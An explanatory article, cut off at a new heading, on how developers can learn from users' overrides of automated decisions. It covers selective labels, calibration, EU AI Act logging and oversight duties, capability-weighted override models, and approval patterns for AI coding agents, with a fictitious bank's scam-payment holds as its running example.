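# Learning from user overrides of automated decisions, and the risks of relying on outcomes that users report

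## Overrides, decision logs and reported outcomes

Many organisations use software to make or propose decisions about individual cases, such as whether a court should release a defendant before trial, how much stock a shop should order, or whether a payment looks like a scam. Often a person can override the decision, either by rejecting it or by changing it. The software usually stores these overrides, and developers use them to improve the system, along with any outcomes the person later reports. This is appealing because people may correct the system in exactly the cases it gets wrong. Whether it works depends on what an override is evidence of and how far developers can trust those reports.

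In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts fixed rules and programmed logic as automated decision-making, even when no machine learning is involved.

### The decision, the response and the outcome

A fictitious bank's system scores every outgoing payment, holds those that look like scams, and prompts the customer to respond. The decision is what the system chooses or recommends for one case, here "hold this payment". The customer can accept the decision, which leaves the payment cancelled, modify it, for example by sending 100 euros instead of 900, or reject it, which releases the payment in full. Modifying and rejecting both count as overrides.

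Acceptance covers every case in which the user goes along with the decision, whether or not the user examined it. A customer who read the warning and agreed with it looks the same in the log as one who never opened the message. The same ambiguity arises with trained staff. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such a high figure may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how far the officers were using their own judgment. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Acceptances under those instructions give a developer almost no evidence about whether the category was right.

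The outcome is what actually happens after someone carries out the decision. If the customer releases the payment, the money reaches an honest builder or a fraudster. The reported outcome is what the customer tells the bank happened, and it may be wrong, late or missing. If the customer leaves the payment cancelled, no money moves and the bank may never learn whether the payee was genuine. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. An outcome is override-aligned if it makes the override look right. For a release, that means the payee was genuine, or only that the customer said so.

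### One record, two labels

An override log holds one record for each decision. The record below, also fictitious, is for a customer who released a payment and complained eight days later.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | 3 March, 14:02 | Places the case in sequence |
| System version | Scam model 7.2 | Ties the score to the model that produced it |
| Input reference | Link to payment details: 900 euros, new payee | Lets a developer reconstruct the case |
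| Score | 0.83 | Estimated probability of a scam |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Score above which the system holds a payment |
| Decision | Hold | What the system did |
| User | Customer 5108 | Who responded |
| Response | Reject, 14:09 | Accept, modify or reject |
| Reason given | "Paying my builder" | The user's own explanation, if any |
| Action | Payment sent in full | What the bank carried out |
| Reported outcome | Scam, 11 March | What the user said happened |
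| Checked outcome | Blank | What an independent check found |

The upper rows are fairly standard. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the EU's AI Act, checks logs for a system identifier, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. It also identifies logs that lack a usable link to the system's version. Without that link, a developer learning from overrides may pool those from two versions and attribute the old version's mistakes to the new one.

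Real logs are less likely to contain the fields further down the table. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says current practice focuses on system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It proposes that logs also record when a person exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. Logs can even omit the user's identity. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs tracked usage by client organisation and not by individual. A developer with logs like these cannot tell whether forty overrides came from one employee who overrides everything or from forty employees who each did so once.

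A label is the answer that a training example marks as correct. The record above supports two contradictory labels. A label based on the customer's decision to release the payment would be "genuine", while one based on the outcome the customer later reported would be "scam". Both entries were logged correctly. The release shows what the customer was willing to do at 14:09, and the report shows what the customer believed on 11 March.

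A system trained on users' choices learns to predict what users will do, while one trained on outcomes learns to predict what will happen, to the extent that the reports are true. Choices have the practical advantage that the log contains one for almost every decision straight away. Outcomes arrive later and for fewer cases, and an empty outcome field for a recent release may only mean that the customer has not noticed a problem yet.

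### Calibration, recalibration and retraining

Many systems attach a score between 0 and 1 to each case as an estimate of how probable some event is. The scores are calibrated if, among the cases with score *s*, a share *s* turn out positive. With *S* for the score and *Y* = 1 for a positive case (here, a scam), the condition is:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*, for every score *s* that the system gives.

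If a system is calibrated, nine in ten of the payments it scores at 0.9 are scams. A calibrated system is not necessarily useful. If one payment in a thousand is a scam, a system that scores every payment at 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish scams from legitimate payments.

Developers can act on an override log by changing the decision threshold, the scores or the model. Moving the threshold is the smallest change, and it alters the decisions but not the scores. For example, the bank could start holding payments that score above 0.8 instead of those above 0.7. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies without changing how the model weighs its inputs. If the bank finds that only 60 of every 100 payments scored at 0.9 are scams, it gives such payments a score of 0.6 from then on. Retraining goes further and changes the model itself by fitting it to new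 examples or rewards. The bank could fit its model to last year's payments, and the new model might then give less weight to the fact that a payee is new.

These changes interact. If the bank recalibrates a score of 0.9 to 0.6 and keeps its threshold at 0.7, it stops holding those payments. Recalibration usually preserves the ranking of cases, and it cannot separate builders from fraudsters if they get the same score because the model uses no information that distinguishes them. Retraining might, but it also lets wrong labels do more damage, because the model can learn patterns in the errors. Both methods need outcomes to track what really happens, and the log has none for the bank's cancelled payments.

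### Why organisations keep these logs

Learning is rarely the only reason for keeping a log, and often not the main one. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* set up Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs and costs of AI workflows, partly to debug its product and understand errors that customers reported, and partly to comply with EU law. Auditors also need logs, because a figure like the 95% for VioGén requires a record of both the recommendation and the officer's response.

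The EU's AI Act applies its logging and oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include listed sensitive uses such as credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products (Annex I). In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that the organisations responsible can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it states what the logs should make possible without specifying the fields.

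Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to halt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. *ComplianceAtlas* treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as separate capabilities, each of which has to work in the time available. The distinction matters because a caseworker who can ignore a recommendation before acting on it may still be unable to undo a decision that has already taken effect.

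Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Six months is short for some kinds of learning. A borrower may default years after the lending decision, and a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period would then have no record to link to the default.

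Article 15 is the provision most directly relevant to systems that learn from their users. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", whose recitals cite delays in technical standards and national frameworks. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), these dates apply to the whole of the Act's sections on high-risk requirements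 and obligations, so the logging and oversight duties take effect together.

Recording and oversight are different duties, and an organisation can meet one and fail the other. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still not support oversight, if nobody can work out from it how the recorded events relate to the question under review. Article 12 also does not expressly require a record of how each case turned out, which is a problem for a developer who hopes to learn from the log.

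The fictitious bank would probably have none of these obligations under the AI Act. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a system whose main intended purpose is fraud detection is not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, however, a system that flags public benefit claims as possibly fraudulent is high-risk, because the flag can delay or suspend the benefit.

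The bank's customers are the people the decision affects, not overseers in the sense of Article 14, which concerns people to whom an organisation assigns that role. The EDPS recommends that organisations also collect feedback from affected people, through forms, appeals and anonymous reports, partly to decide where a model needs recalibration. At the bank, the same person supplies both the override and the feedback on it.

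### A thousand held payments

Suppose the bank's system holds 1,000 payments as likely scams. Customers release 400 of them, of which 100 are scams and 300 are genuine. They leave the other 600 cancelled, of which 480 are scams and 120 are genuine. A payment counts as a scam here if the payee is deceiving the customer, whether or not any money moves. Customers later report 60 of the 100 released scams. They also wrongly report 6 of the 300 genuine payments as scams, perhaps because an honest seller delivered late.

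| | Scam | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, customer reports a scam | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Released, no report | 40 | 294 | 334 |
| Left cancelled | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The bank sees only the table's right-hand column, which shows 400 releases, 66 reports and 600 cancellations. It does not know that 420 of its 1,000 holds were on genuine payments, or that 40 customers lost money and did not report it.

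If the bank treats every release as a correction, it will label 100 scams as genuine, and if it treats every cancellation as agreement, it will label 120 genuine payments as scams. Customer reports are also unreliable, since there are only 66 complaints for 100 scams and six of those complaints are mistaken. If the bank retrains on the releases and reports anyway, the new model will determine which payments are held next, and therefore which customers can override it.

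## What an override says about the recommendation

Three customers of the fictitious bank each release a held payment of 900 euros. Ines is paying a builder who has worked on her house before. Paul is on the phone to a scammer, who has told him that the bank's warning is a formality. Greta presses "release" without reading the warning. If the scores are also the same, the log shows three identical overrides, but they are very different evidence about whether the bank was right to hold each payment.

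The likelihood ratio expresses this difference. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and the claim here is that the payee is genuine. Customers who know their payees, like Ines, release genuine payments much more often than scams, so their releases have a ratio well above 1. Greta would have released either kind of payment, so her release has a ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Scammers coach customers to ignore warnings and honest builders rarely do, so a release that follows coaching has a ratio below 1 and makes it less likely that the payee is genuine.

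The bank held 1,000 payments, and customers released 71% of the genuine ones and 17% of the scams, so they were about four times as likely to release a genuine payment as a scam. The bank cannot see this ratio, which is an average over customers like Ines, Paul and Greta. The ratio would fall if scammers got better at coaching customers, but each release would look the same in the log.

### Five reasons for overriding

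The most detailed attempt to separate overrides by their cause comes from medicine. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that an override is an expert's comparison of two actions, and that a system can learn from it if it accounts for why the clinician disagreed. They cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. People usually read such figures as a sign that the alerts are poor or that staff have grown tired of them.

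The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The software recommends starting the patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never independently started anyone on the drug, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A system that simply counts responses would record two clinicians in favour and one against, but only the internist's response provides much evidence about whether the drug is right for this patient.

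Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override, each calling for a different update. The last column of the table below applies these types to the bank.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What to update | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the system does not, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine | The information the system receives about each case | Ines knows her builder |
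| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The value the system assigns to each action | A customer sees why the bank is suspicious and finds the reason weak |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing: the case stays out of the training data | A customer means to check the payee, but the bill is due today |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The system's information about local rules | A firm has to pay wages on a fixed date |
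| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | The estimate of this clinician's capability, and possibly the support on offer | A customer does not know how to check a payee |

Paul does not fit well anywhere in this table. Capability comes closest, since he cannot recognise the scam, but for low capability Singh and colleagues propose support such as checklists, and a scammer can tell him to ignore those too. Their types are meant for people who override for reasons of their own, which is a reasonable assumption about clinicians but much less so about a bank's customers.

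Clinicians do not normally state which type of override they are making, so the system has to infer it. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each type from the alternative the clinician chose, the clinician's past overrides, what the clinician's colleagues did with the same recommendation, and any reason the clinician gave. Stated reasons are useful but easy to fake, since Paul can enter "Paying my builder" as easily as Ines can.

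Even an override that clearly reflects the user's own judgment may be a poor guide to what the system should do. In *Thinking About The Consequences*, Hendriks, Holstein and colleagues (2026) worked with the provider of a hotel pricing system whose users kept overriding its prices even when it explained them. They traced the excessive overrides to managers' ideas of a fair price, which did not match the market, and to managers not realising how much revenue an override could lose. A system that learned from these overrides would probably set less profitable prices. But a manager who knowingly gives up revenue to charge a fair price has a different goal from the one the software optimises for, and has not made a mistake. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know whether managers still override after seeing the cost. Hendriks and colleagues built a prototype that shows managers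 competitors' prices and the revenue they stand to lose, but tested it only by asking hotel managers to think aloud as they used it.

### Weighting overrides by capability

Singh and colleagues propose a statistical model for overrides that do reflect a view about the recommendation. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for inferring how much people value options from their choices between pairs. Developers also use Bradley–Terry to train language models on human preferences.

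Let *r* be the recommendation, *a′* the action the clinician prefers, and *R* the value of an action for this patient. *R* also depends on how the clinic earns its money, because a referral brings in revenue under some contracts and not under others. The probability that the clinician prefers *a′* to *r* is:

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

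The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two actions are equally good and approaches 1 as *a′* becomes much better than *r*. The variable κ is the clinician's capability in the relevant area of medicine, from 0 to 1, and β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. A higher β means the clinician's choices follow the true values more closely. If *a′* is better than *r* by one unit, a clinician with β = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time.

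The system knows neither the values nor the capabilities, so it estimates them in turn:

1. It holds the values fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well those values predict the clinician's responses.
2. It holds the capabilities fixed and re-estimates the values, giving more weight to responses from more capable clinicians.
3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

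Modifications are especially useful because they show how far, and in which direction, the clinician would move the recommendation, while a rejection shows only that the clinician preferred something else. Similarly, a customer who sends 100 euros instead of 900 probably partly trusts the payee but shares some of the bank's suspicion.

The method needs clinicians who differ in capability and who respond often. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. A bank customer might have one payment held a year, which is far too few to estimate that customer's capability. The bank could estimate capability only for groups, such as customers who have reported a scam before, and each group would include people like Ines and people like Paul.

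### When most users override a correct recommendation

Singh and colleagues designed these weights to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct recommendations because many users lack the skill to carry them out. Suppose the SGLT2 inhibitor is the right choice, but 35 of 50 clinicians (70%) refer the patient to a cardiologist because their capability in this area is only about 0.2. A system that treats all responses equally learns that referral is better and begins to recommend it. Patients then wait longer for a drug they should have had at once, and clinicians never get the help they need to prescribe it. With capability weights, the responses of the 15 skilled clinicians can outweigh those of the other 35.

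Whether the weights reverse the majority depends on β₀, β₁ and the capability of the 15 skilled clinicians, none of which the paper gives. Suppose that their capability is 0.9. If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, each referral has a weight of 1.2 and each acceptance a weight of 1.9, so the 35 referrals still outweigh the 15 acceptances, by 42 to 28.5. If β₁ is 5 instead, the weights are 2 and 5.5, and the acceptances outweigh the referrals by 82.5 to 70. In general, the weights reverse the majority only if a skilled clinician's weight is more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times an unskilled clinician's.

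The example also conflicts with the model. If the recommendation is the better action, *R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*) is negative. Since β is always positive, the formula then gives every clinician less than a 50% chance of overriding, however low their capability. The model could therefore produce only by chance a population in which 70% override a correct recommendation. In the model, unskilled clinicians choose almost at random, but the nurse practitioner in the example consistently avoids an unfamiliar treatment. To represent that behaviour, the model would need a separate term for how difficult an action is to carry out. Without such a term, the weights might still lead to the right recommendation, but they would do so by discounting the 35 referrals, which would remain unexplained.

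The paper reports that tests of the framework's predictions are under way, but it gives no validation results. Its authors work at Altitude and developed the framework during a live deployment of such a system, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Suppression bias is plausible wherever a recommendation takes skill to follow, but it is not yet known how common the bias is or how well the proposed weights correct it.

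### Capability as agreement with the model

A more serious problem is how the system decides who is capable. It gives clinicians higher scores when its current values predict their choices well, so the score in effect measures agreement with the model. An internist may often reject the drug because her patients tell her about problems missing from their records. Her overrides are well founded, but the model cannot predict them, so it lowers her capability score and gives less weight to the overrides from which it could learn the most.

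Sorting overrides by type should help, because hers are context overrides, which should lead the developer to collect more information. But the sorting relies partly on the same comparison with other clinicians. Singh and colleagues suggest that if 85% of highly capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, the rejection is more likely to reflect a lack of capability. This test does little to distinguish a clinician who is wrong from one who noticed something the others missed.

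The result can also depend on where the estimation starts. If the system begins by treating all 50 clinicians equally, it concludes that referral is better and rates the 35 clinicians who refer patients as capable because their choices match that conclusion. It then gives their responses more weight in the next round, which reinforces the wrong answer. If the system instead starts with high capability scores for the 15 skilled clinicians, and the weights are strong enough, it can reach the opposite conclusion from the same log. Singh and colleagues propose basing initial scores on credentials, experience and specialty, and initial recommendations on clinical guidelines, but they also propose weighting all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, when the system is most exposed to this problem.

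The paper acknowledges the circularity and proposes checking the model against patient outcomes. Once the estimates have settled, developers compare the model's preferred actions with outcomes in cases held out of training. If those actions are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is capable.

This check assumes that developers can tell which outcomes an action caused. A patient who goes to hospital after a referral might have gone anyway, and clinicians may refer sicker patients. Singh and colleagues say that developers need causal inference methods to deal with such differences, but leave developing them to others. The check also assumes that developers can see the outcomes, but patients change insurers or receive care elsewhere, and a slow decline is harder to detect in records than a hospital admission.

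The check is also blunt, because it tests the model as a whole. A model that gives good recommendations for most patients could pass while still discounting the internist whose overrides were right for a few. If the model fails, the remedy is to rely more on initial assumptions, such as those based on credentials, but these may be the source of the error.

Even accurate capability scores would leave a problem that Singh and colleagues call amplification bias. Skilled clinicians often train in the same places and pick up the same habits. If they share a mistaken habit, giving their responses extra weight makes the model learn the mistake faster than it would with equal weights. The clinicians agree with each other and with the model, so the problem doesn't show up in the log. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the model with clinical guidelines, other sites and patient outcomes. Early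 checks matter because a system that stops showing a recommendation also stops collecting the overrides that might have corrected it.

### Disagreement that never reaches the log

Users who disagree with a recommendation may still follow it because overriding it has a downside for them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial or release them. An algorithm recommends one or the other, and the judge also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.

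In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, detaining a harmless defendant causes a loss of *c*₁, and releasing one who goes on to offend or fails to appear causes a loss of *c*₂. A judge who cares only about these losses releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the threshold is 20%. The model then adds a personal penalty, Δ, for a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and sees a bad outcome. This might be an audit, public criticism or discomfort at having ignored the advice. The threshold for overriding a recommendation to detain becomes *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). If Δ is 5, it falls to 10%, so the judge now follows a recommendation to detain when the probability is between 10% and 20%.

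A simple version of the model shows how this changes the log. The judge and the algorithm each receive an independent signal, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two signals add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its own signal is above 0.5. With the costs above and no personal penalty, the judge overrides 10% of the recommendations to detain, and 10% of those overrides turn out badly. With the penalty, both figures fall to 5%.

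The judge is now detaining people who would otherwise have been released, and 85% of them would have caused no trouble. The log records all of these cases as acceptances. A developer who looked only at the log might wrongly conclude that both the algorithm and the judge had improved, since overrides had become rarer and more accurate.

As the penalty grows, the judge departs from the recommendation only when certain, so mistaken overrides disappear. A low override rate can therefore mean that users agree with the system or that they are deterred from disagreeing. The Polish managers created such a deterrent when they discouraged overrides of the job-seeker categories. Where the deterrent is strong, a developer should treat each override as stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong, and each acceptance as weaker evidence that it was right.

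This reasoning relies on McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that users judge probabilities correctly. Suppose the fictitious bank refuses refunds to customers who release a payment against its warning. Customers with doubts would then leave more payments cancelled, and Ines would still release hers because she is sure of her builder. But Paul would also release his, because the scammer has made him just as sure.

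McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is uncertain, so that people make fuller use of what they know. Withholding recommendations could also help developers learn from the log. Users who see no recommendation can't simply go along with it, so their choices are better evidence of what they believe.

### How much an acceptance is worth

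Users also accept recommendations without thinking about them. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave measured this with 1,372 participants, who answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others, chosen at random. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

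In these figures, an acceptance was only 1.16 times as probable when the advice was right as when it was wrong. Someone who gave the advice a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 54% after learning that a participant followed it. A rejection was 2.8 times as probable when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so it should raise the probability of an error from 50% to about 73%. Many acceptances together can still be informative, but a system that gives them the same weight as rejections will greatly overestimate how often it is right.

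How much an acceptance tells us about a recommendation also depends on whether users have a reason to check it. In another of the experiments, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rejection rate for wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% with the payment and feedback. Acceptances from the paid group are therefore better evidence that the advice was right, as long as that group did not also reject much more of the correct advice. Most real users fall somewhere between the two groups because they have something at stake but get no immediate feedback.

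### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Many of them ask for permission before they act, so they produce a very large number of acceptances. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 3% of these requests and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The gap does not prove that users neglect the individual requests, since most of those are probably for harmless commands.

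A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so the overall rate may not apply to ordinary work. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because they were the same throughout the session, but testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. A developer who learns from approvals should at least record how many requests the user had already answered.

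People who check an agent's code closely may still approve its other actions without close review, which suggests that identifying careful users and trusting all of their approvals would not work well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they are a reason to avoid using one capability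 score for everything a person does.

Users object much more often once they can see what an agent has done. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's agent, users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified the pushback, and developers who share their logs may not be typical. Even so, a log of only permission requests would miss most of this disagreement.

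The share of an agent's code that users keep is also an unreliable measure of its quality. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that users saved to their projects, users kept 65.0% of what it had written, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Their security results suggest less scrutiny, because an automated scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. But the two kinds of session may involve different projects, so this evidence is only suggestive.

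Users approve and interrupt an agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Many acceptances by experienced users therefore reflect a setting they chose once, and give a developer almost no information about the particular action.

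Interruptions are more like overrides, but they also have mixed causes. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. At least 19% of interruptions were therefore not objections to what the agent had done, and a system that treated every interruption as a correction would train on errors the agent had not made.

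## Outcomes the log cannot show

Even when an override is a clear objection to the recommendation, the log can show the result of only the decision that was made. Suppose the nurse practitioner refers the heart patient to a cardiologist instead of starting the recommended drug, and the patient stays out of hospital for the next six months. The patient might have done just as well on the drug, but nobody can find out because the patient didn't take it.

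Statisticians describe this problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each case. *Y*(follow) is what happens if the user follows the recommendation, and *Y*(override) is what happens if the user overrides it. The override helped if *Y*(override) is better than *Y*(follow), but the log never contains both.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation followed | The patient does well on the drug, but might have done as well after a referral | The patient goes to hospital, but a referral might not have prevented it |
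| Recommendation overridden | The patient does well after a referral, but might have done as well on the drug | The patient goes to hospital, but the drug might not have prevented it |

Suppose clinicians override a drug recommendation for 100 patients, and 80 of the patients do well. The overrides helped if only 60 would have done well on the recommended drug, but did harm if 90 would have. The log is the same in both cases, so the 80 good outcomes do not show that the recommendation would have failed.

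The notation also assumes that the outcome of a case depends only on the decision made in that case, not on how anyone reached it or on decisions in other cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this assumption. At the fictitious bank, the assumption is only roughly true. A customer who has read the warning might ask for an invoice before releasing the payment, and a scammer who fails with one customer may move on to the next.

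### Decisions that hide the outcome

In some settings, one of the two potential outcomes is fixed in advance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial. A jailed defendant's attendance therefore does not show whether they would have appeared if released. Similarly, a cancelled payment causes no loss, whoever the payee is.

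This makes the releases easier to interpret. If Ines releases her payment and her builder turns out to be genuine, that alone shows the bank was wrong to suspect him. The hold might still have done little harm, since she could have rung the bank and paid him the next day.

The cancellations are harder to judge because of selective labels. The outcome is usually known only if the payment is released, the loan granted or the defendant freed. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there were no repayments to check when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

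When lenders normally approve applicants who score above a cut-off, they call approving someone below it a low-side override and refusing someone above it a high-side override.

| | Lender approves | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the cut-off | Low-side override: the borrower repays or defaults | Acceptance: no loan, so no outcome |
| Score above the cut-off | Acceptance: the borrower repays or defaults | High-side override: no loan, so no outcome |

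Suppose a loan officer approves 50 applicants the system would have refused and refuses 50 it would have approved. Ten of the approved borrowers default, and the log shows ten mistakes. Of the refused applicants, 45 may have been people who would have repaid, but the log shows none of those mistakes. A developer who compared the two kinds of override by their visible errors would conclude that refusing is the safer way to disagree with the system.

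D'Amour notes that the errors a lender can observe mostly affect its own finances, while those it cannot observe mostly affect the applicants. A lender that learns only from its log will therefore work on reducing the errors that cost it money.

At the bank, releasing a held payment resembles a low-side override, because the customer allows something the system would have stopped. The high-side equivalent is canceling a payment the system had let through.

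### What the cancelled payments could contain

Suppose the bank learns whether each of the 400 payments that customers released was a scam, and 100 were. It still doesn't know how many of the 600 payments that customers left cancelled were scams. If none were, scams make up 100 of the 1,000 held payments, or 10%. If all were, scams make up 700, or 70%. Without further assumptions or data, the bank can only say that the share is between 10% and 70%. The range is 60 percentage points wide because customers left 60% of the held payments cancelled, so collecting data on more payments of the same kind would not narrow it.

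Such bounds can still be useful. If the held payments had an average score of 0.85, a calibrated system would have caught about 850 scams. At most 700 of the payments could have been scams, so the bank would know its scores were too high without investigating any cancelled payments.

The bounds are also narrower for some questions than for others. Suppose the bank is considering a new model that would release 450 of the 1,000 payments. Customers released 350 of those 450 and left the other 100 cancelled. When the bank compares the model with the customers' decisions, the only unknown outcomes that matter are those of the 100 cancelled payments. The bank can see what happened to every payment a customer released, and a payment that both would stop has the same result either way.

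If a scam that gets through costs 1 and a genuine payment that is stopped costs ℓ, each of the 100 payments either adds a cost of 1 under the new model or saves ℓ. In D'Amour's account of the framework, the range of possible differences between the model and the human decisions therefore has a width of:

(1 + ℓ) × P(the person refuses and the model accepts).

With ℓ = 0.2, the unknown part of the comparison ranges from 100 units worse to 20 units better over the 1,000 payments. That range may be too wide to justify a switch, but the bank can use it to identify which payments to investigate.

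The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the cancelled payments. Suppose investigators pick 60 of the 600, contact the payees, examine the accounts and find 48 scams. That is 80%, which suggests about 480 scams among the 600. Adding the 100 scams among the released payments gives an estimate of 580 scams among all 1,000 held payments, or 58%.

The standard error of the 80% figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%. For all 1,000 payments, the range is about 52% to 64%, which is about 12 points wide, compared with 60 points before the 60 checks.

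That calculation assumes that the investigators choose the payments at random and reach the right answer every time. If they check the payments that look easiest to resolve, or drop the ones they cannot resolve, the interval is no longer reliable. Sixty checks are also far too few to train a model. Spread over ten types of payment, they give about six cases each, which is enough to correct an average but not to find out which builders look like fraudsters.

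Checking is possible here even if no money moves, because the payee is either genuine or not. But a refused loan never produces a repayment record to investigate. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender has to lend to some of them, and it loses money on those who default. For bail, the equivalent is to release people whom a judge would have detained, which puts others at risk and would be hard to defend as a way of collecting data.

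*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance the losses from accepting cases to learn their outcomes against better decisions later. In the simplest case, where the decision-maker ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is to accept cases as long as the estimated chance of success is above a threshold that rises as outcomes accumulate. A lender should therefore lend more freely early on, when it still learns a lot from each loan, than it would if it cared only about the profit on that loan.

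### Why reweighting the visible cases fails

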